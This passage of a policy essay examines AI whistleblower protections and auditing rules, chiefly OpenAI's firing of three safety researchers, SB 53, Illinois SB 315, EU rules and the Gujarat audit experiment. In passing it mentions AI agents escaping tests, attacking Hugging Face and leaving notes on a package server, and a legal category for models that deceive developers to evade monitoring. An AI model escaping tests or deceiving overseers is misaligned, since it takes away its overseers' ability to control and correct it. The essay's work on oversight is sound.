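Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three after an investigation and gave the handling of information as its reason. The researchers also accept that Korbak and Balesni had extensive contact with outsiders and that Wang opened the email, but they dispute that any of this broke the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes policies for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time". A dated copy of the policies would be strong evidence of who is right.

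The public also doesn't know what information OpenAI believes left the company, who received it, or what the vanished messages contained. The researchers mention a rumour that they shared a memo written for the board, but say nobody at OpenAI put that allegation to them. An employer looking for a leak has reason to be suspicious of disappearing messages, but many people use the setting out of habit, and deleted messages can't clear anyone either.

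Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, and two co-authors say OpenAI plainly contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. That criticism goes too far, because a company can give an auditor access without letting every employee decide what to send. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal notes that the firings came weeks after the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI meeting room. But the company has given the public no evidence to judge by, and the accounts could each be partly right if, for example, someone broke a real rule that managers would have overlooked in a less troublesome colleague.

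In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he had previously received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. Two such cases don't establish that OpenAI uses its information rules as a pretext for retaliation, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do and so have more chances to break those rules.

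On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions to answer by November 13. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

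One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. But Mowshowitz reports that METR was among the four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16.

### Why a promise is hard to enforce

The House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could make that promise and claim that it had always kept it, since it says it fired the three for something else. Whether the company keeps the promise depends on why it fires someone, and it holds most of the evidence about that. Few people can work somewhere for years without breaking some rule about documents or email, so an employer who wants a lawful reason to fire someone can usually find one.

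*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes another dismissal with this problem. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whether this was retaliation, and her former colleagues may not be able to either, so they might reasonably keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is true.

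A legal presumption shifts the burden of proof to the employer. If an employer punishes someone soon after a report, the law assumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs within a few months of raising a concern, 40 in retaliation and 60 for good reasons. If employees must prove the motive and only a quarter of the 40 can, 30 people lose cases they should have won. If the employer must instead prove a good reason, suppose it succeeds in 50 of the 60 justified dismissals and also wins 10 of the 40 retaliation cases by using a pretext. That leaves 20 wrong results, 10 against employees and 10 against employers. Employees can do little about evidence they never see, but employers can reduce their share of the errors by keeping better records.

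The presumption will sometimes protect a poor performer who files a complaint to guard against dismissal. A manager who wrote down the performance problems before the complaint should still be able to dismiss that person.

### What current law covers

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but that the law had offered him little protection.

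California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The second ground is easier to meet, because a large developer breaks the act if it fails to follow its own published safety framework.

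Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. Illinois's SB 315, which also requires audits, has the same three requirements.

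These intervals are too long for emergencies. The attack on Hugging Face came only two weeks after OpenAI's alert of June 27. Someone who used the channel on June 27 might have received no update before the attack, and the directors might have heard nothing until September.

SB 53 also protects fewer people than its publicity suggested. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. The three researchers would probably have qualified, but an engineer who maintained OpenAI's package server and noticed agents leaving notes there might not have.

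The limits on who can receive a protected report are a bigger problem. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with power to investigate, but not reports to an outside auditor. It might protect Balesni's discussions with executives and board members, depending on what he told them, but it probably would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR.

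A separate California law comes closest to the presumption described above. Since 2024, courts have had to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reporting lawbreaking. The employer can rebut the presumption. But the law has no special provision for reports of dangers that break no law, and it doesn't include outside auditors among the recipients of protected reports either.

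The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, has a broader presumption of retaliation. If a person reports a violation and then suffers harm at work, the directive presumes that the harm was retaliation, with no fixed time limit, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. The directive also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants. People can report to an internal channel or a public authority, but to the press only under certain conditions. The main weakness is that the directive covers only reports of breaches of law, so it may not protect someone who reports a lawful but reckless decision.

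The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection across the United States. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect warnings about substantial dangers even where no law had been broken. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not force cases into private arbitration. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the federal proposals. The following month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

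A law against retaliation would not guarantee that people win cases under it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud at public companies and uses much the same burden of proof as SB 53. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) found that in the first three years of decisions under the act, employees won only 3.6 percent of cases at the initial stage and 6.5 percent on appeal. Some of the claims were surely weak, but Moberly found that officials often rejected cases by reading narrowly who and what the act covered, without considering the employer's motive. This is a reason to define coverage broadly and precisely when drafting a rule for AI.

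### A rule for employees

A developer could adopt the following rule in its employment contracts without waiting for Congress:

- Protected acts: raising a safety concern, disputing a decision, answering an auditor's questions, or refusing to sign a statement the employee believes is false. A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong.
- Protected recipients: managers, directors, regulators, legislators, and every outside auditor or investigator on a dated list that all staff can see. The list states what each person may receive.
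- Presumption: any dismissal, demotion, or loss of access or shares within 12 months of a protected act counts as retaliation unless the developer proves otherwise.
- Investigation: someone outside the company, whom its executives did not choose, sees all the evidence and reports within 60 days. The employee hears every allegation and can answer it. Until then the employee stays on full pay, but the developer can suspend access to its systems.
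- Remedies: the job back, or two years' pay if the working relationship is beyond repair, plus all shares and legal costs. No settlement can require silence about safety.
- Record: each year the developer publishes the number of complaints, how long they took and how they ended.

The 12-month period is a compromise. Under California's 90-day rule, a patient employer could wait until the next annual review to retaliate. But a much longer period would make managers nervous about every personnel decision involving anyone who had ever raised a concern.

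The list of recipients would have addressed much of the OpenAI dispute before it began. Korbak could have checked whether METR's staff were allowed to receive a given document, and Balesni could have done the same for people at other organisations. If the list had allowed Greenblatt to receive material about the Hugging Face investigation but not model designs, everyone would have known what could be shared with Greenblatt. The list would not protect an employee who sent designs to a competitor or a reporter.

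The presumption would also have applied to Korbak, because OpenAI fired him about five weeks after METR published its report. OpenAI would then have had to show an outside investigator what he shared and which rule that broke. The investigator could also have asked about the board memo and given the three a chance to respond. In Wang's case, the email system's logs and her requests to the IT department should show when she opened the message, how many others she opened and when she asked for her access to be removed. None of this would require the company to publish its secrets.

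The investigator could not recover deleted messages. Developers should therefore give staff a channel for talking to auditors that saves a copy of their messages, which only an investigator can open. Employees would then have evidence to defend themselves, and the company would have less reason to ask for anyone's personal phone.

The remedies matter because employees receive so much of their pay in shares. Money also affects whether people come forward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a federal law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a 30 percent reward would be $300,000, far less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo put at risk. Protecting what employees already own would probably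 do more to encourage them to come forward than a similar reward under the act.

### Outside critics

A developer can't fire its outside critics, but it can use legal action to deter them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. One went to Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home and that they demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another of the nonprofits, said insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute.

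OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding or directing its critics, because Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Calvin denied any such funding. A narrow request about money and contact with Musk would have answered the question, whereas messages about a state safety bill have little to do with Musk's claims. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with a handful of staff has to pay a lawyer to respond. California law lets people who are sued over public speech seek an early dismissal and their legal costs, but this does not cover a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit, which is not a claim against the recipient.

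Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to try to get around them, which can break the terms of service and lead the developer to suspend their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two commitments to protect these researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The second is a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing. The paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that developers could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

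One objection to these protections is that criminals will claim to be researchers. The legal commitment not to sue researchers deals with this fairly well, because a court can decide afterwards whether someone followed the disclosure rules. The technical commitment not to suspend their accounts is harder, since a developer that suspects someone of building a weapon can't wait weeks for an appeal. The developer should be free to suspend the account immediately, provided that a person outside the company reviews the decision within a few days. Vetting researchers in advance would make these cases rarer, but it shouldn't be compulsory, because critics without a university's support would then have no protection.

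*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that passes reports to every affected developer, because a technique that works against one company's model often works against others. The centre would also help researchers at risk of losing their accounts, because it would hold a dated record of their work and their attempt to report it.

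A rule protecting critics should cover public criticism, filing a challenge, lobbying, and good-faith testing. It should protect speech to anyone, but not publishing working attack instructions before the developer has had time to fix the flaw. If a developer closes a critic's account within 90 days of receiving or reading a critical finding, it should have to justify the closure to the outside reviewer and restore the account if it can't.

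Lawsuits need different treatment, because a company must be able to defend itself in court. Before a developer sends a subpoena or legal threat to a critic, a board committee should confirm that the demand is limited to material relevant to the case. The developer should also pay a small organisation's reasonable costs of responding. Each year it should publish how many legal demands it sent to critics and how many of their accounts it closed and reopened.

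### Auditors

Retaliation against an auditor can be almost invisible. A developer can choose not to invite a critical team back, reject particular people, limit which employees auditors may talk to, or let a contract expire. Each choice can have an innocent explanation, and an auditor that hopes to return has a strong incentive not to complain.

The November agreements leave OpenAI considerable discretion of this kind. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but many researchers consider the pilot programme far more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A cautious company might limit any outsider's access at first, so this isn't evidence of retaliation. But assessors who hope to expand their limited access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

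A developer can also hurt an auditor by punishing the auditor's contacts. Korbak knew the systems and people that METR needed to understand. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, the next employee in that role will probably be more careful about what information they volunteer. The rule for employees therefore protects auditors too. An auditor should also have the right to alert the investigator when someone it interviewed loses their job.

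Finance has a useful precedent for making an auditor's departure visible. When an American public company dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and describe any important disagreements the two had over roughly the previous two years. The former auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with that description, so investors can compare the two accounts. A company can still replace a strict auditor, but doing so quietly is much harder.

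An AI developer's contract with an auditor should protect the auditor from retaliation for reaching an unfavourable conclusion, reporting that the developer refused a request, or speaking to regulators or directors without the developer's permission. If the developer cuts access, rejects a member of the audit team or declines to renew the contract within 12 months of any of these acts, it should have to give its reasons to the body that appointed the auditor. That body would decide whether the reasons were good enough. If not, it could restore the access, extend the engagement at the developer's expense, or let the auditor publish its findings so far.

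The developer should still be able to shut out an assessor immediately after a security breach, as long as the appointing body reviews the decision within days. Both sides should then publish a short statement of what happened, with security details removed. An auditor who leaves for an ordinary reason, such as a lack of staff, can say so in a sentence.

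## What laws and pledges require of developers

No American law yet requires an AI developer to hire an auditor, so contract terms can protect auditors only when a developer chooses to hire them. Illinois has passed the first law that will require this, starting in January 2028. Until then, an outsider in the United States can read the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and can report a serious incident to the state. An outsider who wants a developer's decision audited needs the developer's consent.

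The table compares the instruments that come closest to requiring an outside check.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a very large model | Auditors, and developers only if they choose to hire one | Developers that sign, for models with "systemic risk" | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia |
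| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Independence | No financial interest in either direction, and no fee that depends on the result | Also no auditing one's own work, and limits on hiring between the two sides | No dependence on the developer, and freedom from its control | Undefined |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and reports | Controls needed to comply with state law | The model's risks | Whether safety controls work |
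| Who sees the result | The public and the state, after redaction | The developer | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | A committee of the developer's board |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Auditors can lose their registration | Fines under the EU's AI Act | None |
| Start | January 1, 2028 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028; registration from January 1, 2029 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

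### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate the largest developers, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The final California and New York laws did not keep audit duties. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework common to all three laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, but the laws differ mainly on audits.

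The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with no products would be exempt, however capable its models. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

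The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Read literally, the auditor must have engaged such people before but doesn't have to assign any of them to this audit. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety mostly lacks the established standards and practices that accountants have.

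The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either one "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer also cannot "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but a large consulting contract might not, so a firm could perhaps design a developer's safety controls one year and audit them the next. The act also does not stop an auditor's staff from negotiating jobs with the developer during the audit, or the developer from changing auditors every year until it finds an agreeable one. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, so readers can at least question them.

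### What the Illinois auditor tests

The auditor tests compliance with Section 10 of the act, which mostly means compliance with rules the developer has written for itself. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, security and the internal use of its models. One of the ten is how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. An auditor can check that the developer held the review it promised, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the review reached a sensible conclusion.

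An auditor's verdict on OpenAI's restart of its tests on July 7 would depend on the wording of the company's framework. If the framework promised a written risk review before the company resumed any test that agents had escaped from, an auditor would ask for the review and report that it was missing. If it promised only to respond appropriately to security problems, the same restart would probably pass. Section 10 sets no minimum level of detail, and a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises.

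The audit goes slightly beyond a compliance check in two ways. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so an ambitious auditor could compare the published reasons for a release with the company's internal documents. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it would not cover a false reason unrelated to catastrophic risk.

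The auditor need not check whether the developer reported incidents on time or obeyed the whistleblower rules, because those requirements lie outside Section 10. The definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" is also narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might fit that category, but a lawyer could plausibly argue that it does not.

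### Who reads the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected them to obtain some, but the act gives these officials no clear right to one.

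The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Developers must retain an auditor annually from January 2028, and the 30 days start when the report arrives, so the first published audits may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. These fines matter little to a leading developer, but an unfavourable audit would give the attorney general a case that the auditor had already investigated, and customers and journalists could read most of the audit.

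If Illinois designates a federal equivalent to its rules, developers can comply with that instead. The equivalent would have to require independent audits at least about as strict as the state's, so a voluntary federal pledge would not seem to qualify.

### Rules for auditors in California, and a study in Virginia

California's governor signed two bills on September 9, 2026, that regulate AI auditors without making any developer hire one.

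SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for granting it and procedures for suspending or withdrawing it. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider whether an applicant has technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. These auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. They must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but need not report what they found at any developer.

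The law also states that no one has to engage such an organisation, or undergo an audit, to develop or run an AI system in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. An earlier draft, described in an analysis by the California Assembly, would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final version has no such commission. The law does give developers one practical incentive to be audited. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

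AB 1405 has more force, but over auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law without registering. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) fills several of the gaps in Illinois's independence test:

- An auditor may not have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
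- It may not evaluate systems or controls that it materially helped to design or run.
- Its staff may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are working on the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

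Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their own profession's rules. Every auditor must tell the company about any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, but the report goes to the company, which has no duty to publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the register.

Illinois will thus require audits but set few rules on who may do them, while California will set detailed rules for auditors without requiring audits. California's rules may not fill the gap in Illinois, because AB 1405 appears to cover only audits of compliance with California law. A firm checking OpenAI against the Illinois act might not need to register, even if it did all the work in San Francisco.

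As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply to a state agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but the version that became law on April 8 only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asks that commission to evaluate whether such a framework would be feasible and what it would do, and to report by November 1, 2026. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on these measures, overstates the act by saying it directs the commission to recommend licensing legislation.

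### Outside evaluators in Europe

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that make developers assess and disclose their own risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

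Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential material. A developer can go without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A developer that goes without outside evaluators has to explain why in its report to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules.

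The exemption for similar models makes sense for minor updates, because evaluators are scarce and repeating every test would waste their time. But it also lets a developer use its own judgement of a model's safety to skip an outside check on that judgement. The Code also focuses more on models than on developers' decisions about them. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so they would largely not have covered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

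The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents leave doubts about compliance or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. This is the clearest case where someone other than the developer can choose the examiner. But the experts would evaluate a model rather than the developer's decisions, and an ordinary critic cannot make the Commission appoint them. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for a large developer is a far bigger threat than any penalty in Illinois.

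### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on encouragement. An executive order of June 2, 2026, encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked the president in September to publish it. Government reviewers don't depend on the developer for their next contract, but outsiders can't judge the reviews without seeing the criteria.

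The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The government would control the testing, but the programme would test models rather than audit the reasons for developers' decisions.

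On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies made voluntary commitments to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators test those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

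The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. Each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

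The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. That could work well if the auditors help identify weak standards early, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking its own work. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and none of the five commitments covers publishing one.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define what independence requires or who is qualified to do the assessments. Two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour, and one might hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and her proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and independent quality review, would favour firms like hers over a small nonprofit such as METR. Her criticism is still right, because the announced terms don't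 settle, for example, whether OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators count as hiring an auditor.

Speed is the best argument for voluntary terms. The accord calls for auditors within about three months of signing, while the first audit duty in Illinois begins about 18 months after the governor's signature. Nobody yet knows which methods of auditing an AI developer work, and a statute that fixed a poor method in 2026 would be hard to amend. A year of voluntary audits would give legislators examples to copy or avoid. Companies can also promise more than a divided Congress would require. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that company leaders backed the voluntary terms at the White House and that the administration is considering whether to give them legal force.

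That argument is much weaker for the terms that are easy to define. The accord could have barred auditors from reviewing their own work, as California does, without locking in any technical method. A voluntary promise is also most useful when a company wants to keep it, and a company is least likely to want that after a damaging audit.

State law may give the accord some indirect force. California already bans developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's ban takes effect in January 2027. A company could decide against hiring an auditor without breaking either law, but it might have to defend describing a visit from a sympathetic consultant as an independent audit.

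### What outsiders still cannot demand

Suppose that in 2028 a security researcher believes a developer has restarted a dangerous test for bad reasons. Illinois requires the developer to publish a way for people to contact it, but doesn't require it to reply. The researcher can report the events to the state if they meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Officials must review incident reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. The researcher can't sue, though the attorney general can. Months later, a redacted report by an auditor the developer chose might mention the restart, if the developer's framework had a rule about restarts.

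Under European law, a company that builds its products on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a systemic risk. Either step might lead to an investigation, but neither provides a standing way to challenge a developer's decisions.

The audit rules all leave the choice of auditor to the developer, and none expressly requires decision records. An auditor asking about the restart might therefore have to rely on emails and people's memories.

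## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

An auditor has an incentive to please a developer that can hire and dismiss it. Regulators in other fields have weakened this incentive to different degrees, and a developer or legislature could copy any of their methods. The table lists six of these methods in increasing order of auditor independence, with rough guesses about how each would work in AI.

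| Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's executives | The developer | The executives | A close match, because they know who can do the work | Days |
| A committee of the developer's board | The developer | The committee | Directors may need the executives' advice on candidates | Weeks |
| The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, though the licensing body can strike an auditor off | Excludes the unqualified, but also good people without a licence | Days, once the list exists |
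| An authority, from the developer's nominees | The developer | The authority | Usually good, because the developer nominates people who know the field | Weeks or months |
| An authority, on its own | The developer, sometimes through the authority | The authority | Depends on how well the authority knows the field | Weeks or months |
| A lottery among qualified auditors | All developers, through a common fund | The body that runs the lottery | The loosest match | A quick draw, then a longer period of learning |

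The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the financial auditor at American public companies. This takes the choice away from the executives who prepare the accounts. This arrangement would work less well at an AI developer whose directors help decide on releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, would be choosing the auditor of decisions it helped make.

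A list of licensed auditors excludes incompetent ones, but the developer still chooses whom to hire from it. The Indian state of Gujarat used such a list for more than a decade, and researchers who measured the results found that it worked badly.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

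The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the results.

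With the regulator's help, the researchers took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor. They randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to do the work and usually keep a small profit.
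- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning those auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19 percent of the colleges', fell just below the limit, where a false number attracts little attention.

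Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limits under the old system was about 29 percentage points higher than the share the colleges found. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, and false "compliant" readings fell by roughly 80 percent.

Plants under the new system then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The size of the effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

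Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations, so honest audits gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to cut pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where the breach was slight.

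Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported fewer compliant readings at plants assigned to it by lot than at plants that had hired it. So the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. The assessors' integrity, which people often cite to defend an arrangement in AI, may be real, but the Gujarat result shows that the same assessors can behave differently when their incentives change.

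The experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all three. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old system. That suggests accuracy pay had a separate effect, although the researchers did not randomise it and something else could have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have helped on their own, but the evidence is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old system then reported more accurately at such plants.

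Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but is never checked can keep the money without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients, which works against the back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too small to pay for the measurements. A developer that adopts only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same result.

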